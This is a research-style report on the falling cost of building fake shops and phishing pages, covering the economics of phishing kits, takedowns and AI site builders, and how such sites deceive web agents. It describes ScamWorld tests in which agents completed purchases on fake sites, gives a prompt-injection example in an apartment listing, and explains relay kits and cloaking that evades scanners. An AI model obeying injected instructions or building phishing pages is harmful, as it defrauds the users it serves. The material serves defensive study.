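# The falling cost of building fake websites that deceive AI agents

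## What a fake website consists of and how an agent meets it

A web agent is an AI system that operates websites for a user by reading pages, clicking, typing and paying. People now use agents for ordinary errands like shopping and filling in forms, where the agents encounter the same fake shops and login pages that deceive people. A fabricated environment is a website or set of linked pages, with its address, content and signs of credibility, that someone has built to make a visitor believe something false and act on it. This kind of fraud is much older than web agents, but software now does most of the building work, and the visitor may also be software.

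### The fake ALDI shop

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) documents a 2026 case in which a Google search for a "rolling tv on wheels" returned a television at $124.25 in the top sponsored slot. The advert led to a page with the same television at the same price. After about one second, that page redirected the visitor to a shop on a different domain, a throwaway address ending in .shop. The shop used the name of ALDI, the supermarket chain, and listed the television at $86.53, next to counters suggesting that stock was running out. It also displayed the words "Trusted Store" and four certifications, none with an issuer. The real ALDI in Australia sells no such television, as Google's AI-written search summary reported.

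Ramsey's *Scammers buy Google ads to con shoppers with a fake Costco website* also describes an imitation of a real retailer, in this case the American warehouse chain, which shoppers reached through sponsored results for paddling pools. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre separates "clone" shops, which copy a real retailer, from "fake" shops, which need not copy anyone, according to *'Clone' websites catch out Australian customers*, Seniors Discount Club's repost of reporting by the broadcaster ABC. The ALDI shop falls between the two categories because it used a real retailer's name to sell something that the retailer does not stock.

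### The parts, and who makes them now

A fake shop consists of an address, a server, a page design, product text and pictures, reviews and seals, a payment page, and a way to bring in visitors. Several of these also serve as trust signals, which are things on or about a site that suggest it is genuine, such as reviews, seals, a padlock or the age of its domain.

Web addresses used to gain trust slowly. *Semi-automatic identification of counterfeit offers in online shopping platforms* (2015) lists a long-standing account and a good reputation among the marks of a reliable seller. Marx (2024), in *BogusBazaar*, describes a criminal network with more than 75,000 domains that mostly used addresses earlier owners had let expire, preferring those that still had a good reputation with Google. Other operators use typosquatting, which means registering a misspelling or close variant of a known web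 address to catch visitors meant for the real one. With language models, attackers could also register phantom domains, which are unregistered web addresses that the models make up for real brands.

A fake shop needs a server running shop software, and setting that up was once a technical job for each new shop. In BogusBazaar, a core team does it for everyone, and franchisees run the shops day to day. A typical server hosts about 200 shops. Malwarebytes' *Inside a network of 20,000+ fake shops* (2026) describes a separate operation whose domains all lead to 36 IP addresses (the numerical addresses of machines on the internet), an average of more than 550 shops per address.

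Copying a retailer's design by hand means rebuilding its pages and getting the search box, filters and basket to work. Templates removed most of that labour well before generative AI did. BogusBazaar's shops run on WooCommerce, a shop plug-in for the WordPress publishing system, and the network adds names and logos semi-automatically. The 20,000 shops that Malwarebytes mapped run on Sellvia, a legitimate American platform that supplies templates, product catalogues and payment processing to small sellers. Their six apparent designs were two themes with cosmetic changes. The equivalent for stealing logins or payment details is the phishing kit, a ready-made package of copied pages and server code. Phishing-as-a-service rents out such kits by subscription, with hosting, updates and a control panel.

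Generative tools can produce pages for which no template exists. Wu and colleagues wanted working copies of reported scam sites to test agents on, but the archived copies often had only the landing page and no checkout. They had a coding assistant write the missing pages and an image model create the missing pictures, then reviewed the generated scripts and design changes by hand. *ShopGym* (2026) presents a pipeline that generates entire sandbox shops for testing agents, including filters, search suggestions, promotional pop-ups and purchase controls. Neither project is evidence of what criminals do, but a fake shop needs the same pages.

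Product listings have always been easy to steal. Netcraft, a company that tracks online fraud, found fake stores whose listings matched Amazon's down to the product identifier. Verbatim copies are easy to recognise, but SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that criminals use language models to rewrite scraped descriptions, which makes the listings more convincing and raises them in search rankings. Fake stores still steal pictures too, though some appear to generate them as well. Malwarebytes' *More than 100,000 fake stores are out to steal your card details* (2026) covers DoppelCart, a cluster of almost 119,000 domains. Some of its shops load product photographs directly from the real retailer's servers. Ramsey (2026), in *Beware sneaky copycat shopping websites*, found what looked like AI-generated clothing photographs on a fake Marks and Spencer site, but traced five of the site's images to a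 clothing shop in Hong Kong.

*Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* (2019) identified 43 providers of fake app reviews. Some sold reviews outright, and others ran exchanges on which developers reviewed one another's apps for credits. In both cases a person had to write each review, but a language model can now do the writing. Fake seals never took much work, since a seal with no issuer behind it is only a picture. The padlock is weaker evidence than many shoppers suppose, because it shows that the connection is encrypted, and a fraudster can encrypt a connection as well as anyone.

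Generative tools have changed the payment page, where the operator collects money or card details, less than any other part of a fake website. BogusBazaar steals card details and charges for goods that mostly never arrive, sometimes doing both to the same victim: a false payment form records the card details and shows an error, then the shop forwards the customer to a working payment service, which charges the card. DoppelCart's checkout pages send card numbers to the operators as the customer types them, along with one-time codes from the bank when they can get them. To take a real payment, the operator also needs a merchant account with a payment company. Recorded Future's *Brand impersonation, online ads, and malicious merchants* uses linked merchant accounts to distinguish purchase scams, which have them, from phishing sites. A coding assistant can write a checkout form in minutes, but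 it cannot open a merchant account in a false name. When a payment company blocks a payment page, BogusBazaar can replace it without changing the shop front.

The last part is a way to bring in visitors. The ALDI operator bought a search advert, and the fake Marks and Spencer site reached its victim through a pop-up in a solitaire game. Expired domains with a good search reputation bring some visitors for free, which is presumably why BogusBazaar likes them. An extra page between the advert and the shop, like the one in the ALDI case, is also a convenient place for cloaking, which means showing different pages to different visitors. For instance, the operator can show a harmless page to a security scanner and a fake one to an agent.

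### What the agent receives

A web agent works in a loop. In the version that Google documents for its Gemini models, an application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model returns an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The application performs the action and sends back a new screenshot. Google's sample code also sends the page's current URL as text. The loop repeats until the task is finished.

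Screenshots are one of three common ways to present a page to an agent. The second is the page's code, either the HTML or the DOM, which is the tree of elements that a browser builds from the HTML. The third is the accessibility tree, which browsers produce for screen readers. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) defines it as the subset of the DOM that contains only elements relevant and functional for presenting content. Each entry gives an element's role and label, so a button appears as little more than the word "button" and its caption. This makes the tree much shorter than the HTML. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field took over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the tree.

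Every format leaves something out. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll to find a button further down the page, while one that reads code may already have that button in its input. Trees lack information wherever a site's developers neglected their labels. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* says that the agent in the company's Atlas browser interprets pages through ARIA tags, the labels and roles that developers write for screen readers, and advises developers to label their buttons and forms well. Because each format has gaps, many designs combine them. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives the model both screenshots and the tree, which by default covers only visible elements.

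That advice is sound, but it helps fraudsters just as much. Whoever builds a site writes its labels, so an agent can operate a well-labelled clone as easily as the original, and perhaps more easily than a legitimate shop with neglected labels. The tree can record that an image is labelled "verified seller", but not whether anyone verified the seller.

### Cues that an agent lacks or ignores

Some cues never reach the agent. Anthropic's tool gives it an image of the rendered page with "no surrounding desktop or window frame", so it can't see the browser's padlock. This is a small loss, because a padlock proves little. The agent does get the address, as text. When Wu and colleagues hid the address from their agents, the results barely changed, which suggests that the agents had not been relying on it much.

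People have lost several of the cues they once used to spot fake websites. The 2015 work on counterfeit offers lists low prices, spelling mistakes and missing seller details as indicators. *Woman orders $66 gown online. What arrived was 'unwearable'* (Matarese and Hanford-Ostmann, 2026) reports that misspellings and dead links used to reveal fake shops, but no longer do because of AI. Some fake shops still contain careless mistakes. Silent Push, a security company, found a web address imitating the tool retailer Harbor Freight that carried a copy of the Wrangler jeans shop.

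Most of the remaining cues are outside the pages that lead to the checkout. Malwarebytes advises shoppers to search for the exact address together with the word "scam", and to compare the contact details and returns policy with those of the real retailer. Google's *6 tips to stay safe online and spot modern advertising scams* (Courington, 2026) recommends verifying who placed an advert. An agent could do most of these checks, but agents in ScamWorld rarely did. Of 492 runs in which an agent went through with the harmful action, only 13 included a visit to an About, terms, reviews or contact page. Two models had explicit permission to consult other websites but did so in none of 100 runs. The experiment had no human comparison group, so it does not show that people are more careful. It also began with the agent already on the site, so it cannot show whether an agent would have clicked the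 ALDI advert.

Mass production also leaves traces that are good evidence of a fake, but only someone with many shops to compare can detect them. For example, the business name and address on the fake Marks and Spencer site also appeared on 22 similar sites, and 96% of confirmed DoppelCart shops reportedly had identical build files.

### A false setting is not a prompt injection

Most research on attacks against web agents concerns a different attack, prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it as instructions in outside content meant to make a model do something the user did not ask for. It works because language models cannot reliably distinguish data from instructions, a limitation that Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) calls fundamental. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding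 prompt injections* (2025), a user asks an agent for help finding an apartment, and the agent obeys text in one listing that tells it to choose that listing whatever the user's preferences.

The fake ALDI shop doesn't need any such text. The user asks for a television and the agent orders one, so every step matches the request even though the shop is fake. As Wu and colleagues put it, an agent "need not deviate from the user's task to cause harm". Anthropic runs classifiers over what the browser returns, and when they flag a possible injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction really came from the user. When an agent buys from a fake shop, the instruction to buy did come from the user, so that check would not expose the fraud.

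The line between prompt injection and a fake website is not always clear. OpenAI reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates a person's trust rather than exploiting a machine's flaws, and that detecting them becomes as hard as detecting a lie. *LoginTrap* (2026) distinguishes text and visual injection from a third group of attacks, which work through deceptive interfaces and invented contexts rather than through explicit malicious instructions alone. Some fake shops will surely contain injected text too. The test is whether the fraud still works after every sentence addressed to the agent is removed. The ALDI shop passes this test, and this report examines the economics of frauds like it, which rely on a false setting.

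### Paying once, checking every time

The operator of a fake shop pays to build its pages once and can then show them to every later visitor at almost no extra cost. To be safe, each agent may have to check the shop every time it visits. Verification cost is the money, time and computation spent on checking a site, plus the business lost to false alarms, in which a check wrongly judges a legitimate site fraudulent. Users may also have to do part of the work. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's agent asks the user for confirmation before it completes a purchase, though the user may never have looked at the shop. An agent that skips checks risks being deceived. This risk is usually measured by the deception rate, the share of test runs in which an agent completes the harmful action on a fake site. In ScamWorld, it ranged from 11% to 35% depending on the model.

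This comparison overstates the fraudster's advantage. The fraudster has to keep paying for adverts and replace any web address or payment page that a shop loses. Defenders can also share their work through blocklists, which are lists of known malicious addresses that browsers and filters refuse to open. One check that adds a site to a blocklist can protect many visitors. How much this helps depends on whether the site is listed before its operator moves on, and on whether the site showed the scanner the same page as the agent. If neither happens, each agent has to check sites itself, and the question is whether it can do so cheaply enough to keep pace with the falling cost of the fakes.

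## What criminals pay for phishing kits and services

Sellers of phishing kits have to advertise to strangers, so researchers can read many of their prices. The best-documented price is for Tycoon 2FA, a phishing-as-a-service operation that appeared in August 2023 and specialised in Microsoft 365 and Gmail accounts. Published accounts of its price differ. Techzine, a technology news site, gave about $120 to $350 per month. Cloudflare (2026), whose network carried most of Tycoon's pages, gave a starting price of roughly $120 but no period. Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) resolves the discrepancy by giving a period for each price. Prices started at $120 for 10 days and $350 for a month, though they could vary, so treating $120 as a monthly fee understates the price by about two thirds.

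### Prices since 2022

The closest earlier comparison is EvilProxy, a rival service of the same type. When the security company Resecurity reported on it in September 2022, it cost $150 for 10 days and $400 for a month, with higher rates for attacks on Google accounts. Ransom-ISAC's *New Tool in the Wild* (31 March 2026) gives a full price list for BlueKit, a newer rival.

| Service | Date of report | Shortest plan | One month | Per day, monthly plan |
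|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilProxy | September 2022 | $150 for 10 days | $400 | about $13 |
| Tycoon 2FA | March 2026 | $120 for 10 days | $350 | about $12 |
| BlueKit | March 2026 | $90 for 7 days | $350 | about $12 |

The price of a month's access to this kind of service therefore fell by only an eighth in three and a half years, before inflation, and at least one newer service costs more. EvilTokens had subscription tiers from $600 to $1,500 in June 2026, according to SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026), which relays a report by the security company Huntress and does not give the length of a subscription. EvilTokens also uses a different technique, device-code phishing, which tricks the victim into approving a login that the criminal started, so its price is not directly comparable. The 1,380% in the headline is the rise in all device-code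 phishing, not just EvilTokens, according to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026), which is based on an early look at the Huntress report.

Some phishing kits are free. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a platform called Sniper Dz that offers its phishing pages at no charge. Free kits existed by 2008, when Cova, Kruegel and Vigna studied a large collection of them in *There Is No Free Phish*. Criminals could therefore get copied login pages for free long before generative AI, so AI could not lower the price of those pages.

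The price of phishing kits has changed less than the amount of work they save the buyer. Varonis' *Meet Bluekit* (2026) says that criminals used to buy a fake page from one seller, a tool for rotating domains from another and an SMS service from a third, then connect them on their own servers. BlueKit sells all of these together. It had more than 40 templates in March, and Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026) reported 97 brands in 176 variants by September. A criminal who only wants Microsoft logins gains little from the other 96 brands, but still saves the work of assembling the parts. The evidence that fakes now take less skill and time to build is much stronger than the evidence that subscription prices have fallen.

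### How a relay kit works

An ordinary phishing kit shows a copy of a login page and stores whatever the victim types. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone, made a stolen password much less useful. Relay kits get around it by passing the login through to the real site as it happens. Cloudflare and Microsoft describe essentially the same sequence for Tycoon:

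1. The victim follows a link and sees what looks like the usual login page, at an address that the criminal controls.
2. The victim types a username and password, and the kit's server immediately submits them to the real site.
3. The real site asks for the second proof. The kit passes on the request, and the victim answers it.
4. The real site accepts the login and sends back a session cookie, a piece of data that saves the user from logging in again on every page. The kit keeps it.
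5. The criminal loads the cookie into another browser and is inside the account, with no password or code to enter.

The cookie can go on working after the victim changes the password, unless someone also ends the account's open sessions.

A relay is hard to detect by testing because its responses come from the real site. A visitor who suspects an ordinary fake can type a wrong password and see whether the page accepts it, but a relay can return the real site's error. Some services do not even need to copy the page. Starkiller, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes, loads the brand's own login page in a browser on the criminal's side and forwards everything the victim enters. The address may be the only visible sign of the fake for a person or a web agent.

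A passkey is a login credential that works only on the site for which the user created it, so a relay at another address can't use it, however convincing the page looks. Device-code phishing avoids this obstacle. According to Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026), it abuses a login method meant for devices like televisions, where typing a password is awkward. The service issues a code, and the user enters it on a phone or computer to approve the device. In the fraud, the device belongs to the criminal. The victim signs in on the genuine site, so checking the page's address reveals nothing suspicious.

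### What the subscription buys

Tycoon's customers got templates for Microsoft 365, Outlook, Google and other brands, but most of the features Microsoft lists have little to do with how a page looks. The control panel set up hosting and redirects, tracked each victim, and stored stolen cookies or forwarded them over Telegram. The operators also posted regular updates.

Much of the service consisted of keeping security scanners out. Tycoon showed visitors a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated visitors) and checked for signs of browser automation or a connection from a data centre. As a standard feature, it also included cloaking, which sent visitors who failed these checks to a harmless site or an error page. Its addresses often lasted only 24 to 72 hours, which made it hard to keep blocklists up to date. *One Phishing Kit, 29 Fake Banks* (Talampas, 2026) describes a smaller case of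 disposable addresses, in which a single kit ran 29 fake banking sites and most of their domains had little or no reputation record when they first appeared.

The same filters may also block some web agents. An agent that drives an automated browser from a data centre resembles a scanner, so Tycoon would probably have blocked it. An agent that works inside the user's own browser at home looks more like a person. A criminal could loosen the filters to target agents, but this would also let in more scanners, and the site would probably be blocklisted sooner.

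Generative AI helps make harmless decoy pages as well as fraudulent ones. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that the operators typically used it to make decoys for visitors from outside the target area. Athena StealthRoute, a platform that the security company Abnormal AI identified in August 2026, sells AI-written lures, decoy pages, domain management and cloaking, but leaves the theft of logins to other services, according to Maundrill (2026), in *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious*. Abnormal AI found about 89,700 messages with the platform's link pattern at some 2,280 organisations in the six months to 9 October. Maundrill gives no price, but the platform is good evidence that criminals will pay for concealment separately from theft.

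Criminals also pay for hosting with a respectable history, which provides a trust signal that a new domain lacks. *Microsoft disrupts phishing network behind more than a billion scam messages* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes YAM Store, a marketplace that sold three phishing kits alongside access to Microsoft and Google cloud accounts. One of the kits had more than 2,335 templates for over 139 countries. The marketplace sorted the accounts by age, subscription type and kind of organisation, including schools and nonprofits. Its operators had hijacked some accounts and obtained others for organisations they had made up, probably with the help of AI-generated content and forged documents.

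Some services keep working after the victim logs in. CloudSEK, a company that monitors criminal markets, catalogued 87 BlueKit templates and found that five of them automate steps such as changing the victim's password or adding a passkey that the criminal controls.

### What one fake page costs

A subscriber can spread the fee over many pages. Suppose a subscriber pays Tycoon's $350 fee for a month and always has five campaigns running, each of which changes its address every 48 hours, the middle of Microsoft's range. That makes 75 addresses in 30 days, at $4.67 each. Tycoon did not send email, so the subscriber also needs a mailing service and perhaps rented computers. Assuming these cost $200 in total and domains cost $50, the month costs $600, or $8 per address.

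On the same assumptions, a beginner who pays $120 for 10 days and runs one campaign gets five addresses at $24 each before the extras, about five times the busy subscriber's $4.67. The two pay almost the same per day, so nearly all of the difference comes from volume. One more address costs the busy subscriber almost nothing because the panel rotates addresses automatically.

The number of campaigns is a guess, and most customers may have run fewer. Trend Micro, a security company, counted about 2,000 Tycoon users and over 24,000 domains since 2023, or about 12 domains per user. The average would be lower if the user count excludes customers who had already left. One domain can carry many addresses, so the average does not rule out 75 a month, but it is also consistent with many customers doing very little.

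*Scammers use genuine Google sign-ins to sell costly, unverified AI subscriptions* (Markovic, 2026) describes a case closer to the fake shops that a web agent might visit. More than 100 fake AI subscription sites used a $249 toolkit and charged up to $2,000 a year. The software cost less than $2.50 per site if a single group bought the toolkit once, or $249 per site if every site had a separate buyer. In either case, one sale at the top price would have covered the price of the toolkit eight times over.

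### The takedown of Tycoon 2FA

On 4 March 2026, Microsoft, Europol and a group of security companies moved against Tycoon. Microsoft seized 330 domains under a US court order, and authorities in six European countries seized infrastructure. Cloudflare banned thousands of domains and put warning pages in front of those that nobody could legally seize. By mid-2025, Tycoon accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft was blocking, according to the company's *Defending the gates*.

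By the time of the takedown, however, Tycoon seems to have been well past its peak. Okta, which manages logins for other companies, detected 11,199 Tycoon attempts in July 2025 but only 885 in the month before the seizures.

Activity came back quickly. CrowdStrike saw daily volumes fall to 25% of their earlier level on 4 and 5 March, then recover fully. It dates the start of the recovery to the day of the announcement. Some of the domains used afterwards had been active since 2025, so the operation had probably missed them. Okta noticed new hosting within one to two days. It counted 1,470 attempts from the takedown to the end of March, two thirds more than in the month before, and then 631 in April.

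The April figure is the best sign that the takedown had a lasting effect, but detections had been falling for months beforehand, so April may just continue that trend. Fewer Tycoon attempts also may not mean less phishing, because some of Tycoon's customers appear to have moved to device-code phishing. Okta found redirect chains and evasion methods similar to Tycoon's in recent device-code campaigns.

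Microsoft argues that such sustained pressure steadily raises the cost and risk of cybercrime, citing arrests in Egypt and Nigeria, services that shut down, and sellers who became more cautious. Tycoon's operator refused to sell to Microsoft's investigators without a trusted intermediary, which must also put off some real customers. CrowdStrike partly agrees. It expects the takedown to have hurt Tycoon's reputation and disrupted its customers, but it found no material decline in successful break-ins and knew of no arrests connected to this operation. Okta also thinks imposing costs on criminals is worthwhile, even though profitable ones adapt.

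If those costs were large and lasting, they should eventually raise prices or make services harder to buy. Four weeks after the takedown, BlueKit was advertised at $350 a month, the same price as Tycoon, with no vetting of customers. This is the opposite of what Microsoft's argument would predict, but one advert is weak evidence about the whole market, since a new service may charge little to attract business. Mascellino (2026), in *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages*, reports that another service, the Outsider kit, also recovered, generating 700 new pages after a disruption led by Google. Takedowns clearly interrupt criminals' work for some days, but there is little sign yet that they make new fake pages more expensive.

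### Easy entry and low profits

Cheap kits do not necessarily make phishing lucrative. Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio of Microsoft Research argued in *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008) that phishers compete for a limited pool of victims' money, much as fishermen in open waters compete for fish. Each newcomer takes some of what the others would have stolen. Too much phishing can also shrink the pool, because victims become warier and banks tighten their defences.

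Let *E* be the total effort of all phishers, *R(E)* the total money they take, and *c* the cost of one unit of effort, including what the phisher could have earned elsewhere. A single owner controlling all phishing would stop expanding once an extra unit of effort brought in less than *c*. With open entry, people keep joining past that point because a newcomer can expect roughly the average return, *R(E)/E*. They stop joining when that average falls to *c*. At that point *R(E) = cE*, and the typical phisher earns no more than in other work.

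A cheaper or easier kit lowers *c*. Suppose phishers' total takings are *R(E)* = 100*E* − *E*². If *c* is 40, effort settles at 60 and takings are 2,400. If *c* falls to 20, effort rises by a third to 80, but takings fall by a third to 1,600. Takings fall only if there is already a lot of phishing. If *c* instead drops from 80 to 60, when there is less phishing, effort doubles from 20 to 40 and takings rise from 1,600 to 2,400.

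Phishing increases in both cases. That matters more for a web agent than whether phishers earn a good living, because the agent may have to check every site it encounters, including those that never make a profit.

The model makes two doubtful assumptions, that the supply of targets is fixed and that all phishers are equally able. Relay kits reopened accounts that multi-factor authentication had largely closed off, and agents with access to payment cards could add targets that hardly any phishers have exploited yet. Phishers who reach new targets early can do well until others follow, and skilled ones may keep doing well after that. Kit sellers are in a better position than most of their customers because they collect the subscription whether or not the customer steals anything.

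### What advertised prices leave out

Customers do not always pay the list price. Tycoon's prices varied, and BlueKit's resellers can offer the service under their own brand. CloudSEK also found reseller settings for the cost of text messages and of tasks on virtual machines, so customers may pay for more than the subscription.

Adverts are also a poor guide to quality. BlueKit's operators call their pages "pixel-perfect", but the March price list was for a beta version. Netcraft's *Bluekit Phishing-as-a-Service* later confirmed that the service was operating at scale, with about 70 hostnames detected in a week. Criminals also cheat one another. Cova, Kruegel and Vigna found that many free kits secretly sent the stolen data to the kit's author. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio argued that swindlers in effect tax every deal in underground markets,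 because buyers can't tell good merchandise from bad before they pay.

Income is even harder to estimate. If all 2,000 of Tycoon's users had paid $350 in the same month, the service would have taken in $700,000, but some surely bought shorter plans or had stopped paying. Microsoft links Tycoon to an estimated 96,000 victims since 2023, or about 48 for each of those users. A subscriber's income from 48 stolen logins depends on what the accounts gave access to and how much went to the people who sent the emails and moved the money.

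## Field reports on AI site builders and cloned shops

A phishing kit contains pages for only the brands its seller chose to copy. A criminal who wants a different page can now use an AI site builder, a service that turns a written description into a working website and usually hosts it too. Most of the published reports concern Lovable and Vercel's v0, both legitimate products with many ordinary customers.

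### Copied login pages on v0

In *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites*, Bordjiba and De la Hoz (2025) reported in July that attackers had used v0 to copy several brands' login pages, including that of an Okta customer. The attackers also stored the brands' logos on Vercel's servers, so the pages loaded nothing from addresses that scanners already treated as suspicious. The researchers then reproduced the technique. They needed only a one-sentence request to copy Okta's own login page, according to Axios' *Hackers abuse generative AI tool to create phishing sites in 30 seconds*. Their demonstration is the only build the article describes, although its headline attributes the 30-second speed to hackers.

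Okta did not say how many sites it had found, and it had no evidence that they had stolen anyone's login. Its head of threat intelligence told Axios that criminals had begun using generative AI to build the sites as well as the messages leading to them. Vercel blocked the sites Okta had identified and began working with Okta on a way for outsiders to report others. These measures may not stop determined users, because Bordjiba and De la Hoz also found, on the code-sharing site GitHub, copies of v0 that people can run without Vercel.

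By May 2026, Cofense, an email security company, had seen v0 pages in several live campaigns. *Steal Smarter, Not Harder* (DeHarty, 2026) describes one in which a supposed recruiter for Nike or Adidas sent victims to a fake calendar invitation and then to a fake Facebook or Google login. Another campaign copied Spotify's login page and then asked for card details. DeHarty also had v0 draft a Microsoft login page before the service required an account to continue. Accounts are free, and the paid tier starts at $20 a month, compared with $350 for Tycoon 2FA.

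DeHarty's claim that v0 combines all the components of a phishing kit in one simple interface seems too strong. Tycoon's subscribers paid in large part for it to relay logins and filter out scanners. DeHarty mentions v0 pages that detect analysis tools, but gives no example of one that relays a login. DeHarty also reports a significant increase in abuse, but gives no figures in the text. The accompanying chart covers all of Vercel and starts in 2022, before v0 existed.

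Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (2026) traces the history of a fake copy of the company's own website. Someone registered the domain in 2019 and added Malwarebytes branding in 2022, along with security articles in Indonesian that probably helped its search reputation. The site later went blank, then came back as a full clone. A tag in its code suggested it was built with v0, an AI website builder. Links in comment spam brought in visitors, and the PayPal checkout hid the merchant's name. The builder saved the operator the work of copying the design, but it didn't supply the domain's history, the visitors or the payment account.

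### Lovable addresses in malicious email

The largest numbers come from Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, published in August 2025. Proofpoint, which filters email for companies, had detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable web addresses every month since February. A single site can have many addresses, so the number of sites may be lower.

Trend Micro counted sites instead and got far smaller numbers. It found fake CAPTCHA pages on 52 sites hosted by Vercel, 43 by Lovable and three by Netlify, another hosting company. The two counts are compatible because Trend Micro looked for only one type of page and each company sees different email. But "tens of thousands" could easily mislead readers about how many sites criminals had built.

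In February 2025, one campaign sent hundreds of thousands of messages and reached more than 5,000 organisations. Its Lovable page showed an arithmetic puzzle, and visitors who solved it went on to a fake Microsoft login that ran on Tycoon, a rented phishing kit. Lovable supplied a cheap, disposable entry page but did not replace the kit. A June campaign of nearly 3,500 messages imitated the delivery company UPS and collected card details on Lovable itself. Lovable made free users' projects public, so anyone on the platform could copy the project the campaign's operator used and rebrand it with a prompt, in effect getting a free phishing kit.

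Proofpoint also tested Lovable. Its researchers made working phishing sites, including the server code, with one or two prompts. Lovable refused none of their requests and added persuasive wording of its own. In an earlier test by the security company Guardio, Lovable resisted phishing requests less well than Claude or ChatGPT, according to SC Media's *Lovable AI most likely to be harnessed in phishing*.

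Lovable appears to have responded more fully than Vercel. It took down a group of hundreds of phishing domains within a week. In July 2025 it began checking users' prompts and scanning published sites daily. Guardio now also scans every Lovable site at publication. Lovable says its filter blocks about 1,000 projects a day and its staff removed over 300 sites in two weeks. On those figures, the filter stops nearly 50 projects for every site that staff remove later. This ratio does not count sites that the filter and staff both missed, and some of the blocked projects may have been false alarms.

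It is hard to tell how much the July controls helped. Proofpoint published too soon afterwards to measure their effect. Trend Micro saw fake CAPTCHA campaigns rise again in August but did not say which of the three hosts the campaigns used.

### Publishing without an identity check

In May 2025, Unit 42 found two phishing pages on a website builder. Unit 42 said the builder let people publish without email or phone verification. One page offered a free coupon and the other advertised gift cards. Neither collected logins itself, but both linked to pages that did. Unit 42 called attacks of this kind "relatively rudimentary" and thought they might not fool most people.

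Unit 42's researchers also asked the same builder for a site in the name of their parent company, Palo Alto Networks. This time the builder required a valid email address to open a trial account, but the address did not have to belong to Palo Alto Networks. The builder produced a draft in 5 to 10 seconds, with believable descriptions of firewalls and other services. The researchers did not publish the draft. Unit 42 did not name the builder and reported no response from it.

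The draft did not copy the company's real design. A person might notice this, but a web agent that reads only the accessibility tree probably would not.

### Cloned shops before AI builders

*SCAMMAGNIFIER* (Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the scale of template-built fake shops. Every day from May 2023 to June 2024, the researchers took a feed of newly registered domains, waited 14 days for the sites to become active, and ran a classifier on those that were shops. It flagged 46,746 of 1,155,237 shopping domains, or 4%. Experts checked 1,000 of the flagged sites and found that 23 had been flagged by mistake.

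A program then chose a product on each flagged site, put it in the basket, filled in the forms and stopped just before paying. On some sites, this revealed the merchant ID, the number that a payment company assigns to a business after checking its identity and bank account. The researchers gave one payment company the IDs it had issued, and the company linked them to 14,394 domains. Ten merchant IDs accounted for 55% of these domains, and the most widely used ID was linked to 974.

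Nearly all the fraudulent shops used ordinary commercial shop platforms (59% Shopify, 19% Wix and 19% Squarespace). Bitaab and colleagues found the same pictures on many of the shops, often taken from real retailers, and text that barely changed from one shop to the next. Some "About us" pages contained a legitimate shop's details.

AI can save little on design in a large campaign because the operator can reuse one template across many shops. The ten busiest merchant IDs had about 785 domains each. If an operator paid a designer $2,000 for a template and used it on 785 shops, the design would cost about $2.55 per shop, so a free AI design would save only that much. Someone who wants just one copy of one brand would save the whole $2,000. AI builders should therefore help small and one-off frauds the most, as long as the people running them can use the tools well.

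The study's data begin six months after ChatGPT's release, so they don't show clearly what happened before generative AI. But *Tracing Cryptocurrency Scams* (2020) found the same pattern earlier. It grouped scam websites by their content and found that 1,359, roughly a third of its sample, shared one structure: a payment address, a QR code and a fake log of successful payments. Scammers have also kept using templates since AI builders arrived. In *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams that begin with a message, 42 of the 218 websites in the largest group used the same homepage.

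A shared template does not prove fraud, however. The 20,000 Sellvia shops that Malwarebytes mapped had similar designs and servers, but honest small sellers on the same platform might too. Malwarebytes reported no test purchases, so some of these shops may deliver goods, even if poor ones.

Netcraft first saw AI-written product descriptions on fake shops in July 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Black Friday shoppers targeted with thousands of fraudulent online stores*. Netcraft also found a 110% increase in domains hosting fake shops between August and October. AI may have contributed, but fraudsters also open more shops before Black Friday, and the figure does not separate the two causes.

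AI could have a bigger effect by making each copy slightly different. Investigators found most of these campaigns because the shops looked alike or reused the same text. A builder that produces a new design each time would remove that evidence, though the shops might still share servers or merchant accounts.

### What criminals say about the tools

Criminals' conversations provide the strongest evidence that AI has changed less than the security companies suggest. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They looked for terms like "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having an AI write software from plain-language requests) and found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025.

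The researchers sorted the threads into topics by computer and read 3,203 of them closely: 300 chosen at random, 300 spread across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model had selected as relevant to vibe coding. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random threads were essential because the model's selection alone would have made vibe coding look far more common than it was.

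Ready-made templates were still the norm on these forums. Criminals already shared website templates, scripts and code, which beginners found more useful than a chatbot. People who ran low-quality websites for advertising income used language models to write large numbers of articles, but they mostly put the text into existing templates. AI tools mainly saved time for people who could already program. Many forum users asked for free access to "dark" chatbots made for criminals, but few reported success with them.

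Forum members also still had to do a good deal of work themselves. They complained that AI-generated pages had bloated code that search engines handled badly. One recommended v0 for prototypes but said its pages needed cleaning up before they could attract search traffic. Others edited generated text to make it sound human, or introduced automated posts slowly to avoid bans. Hughes and colleagues found no market for AI services that set up servers or cash out stolen money.

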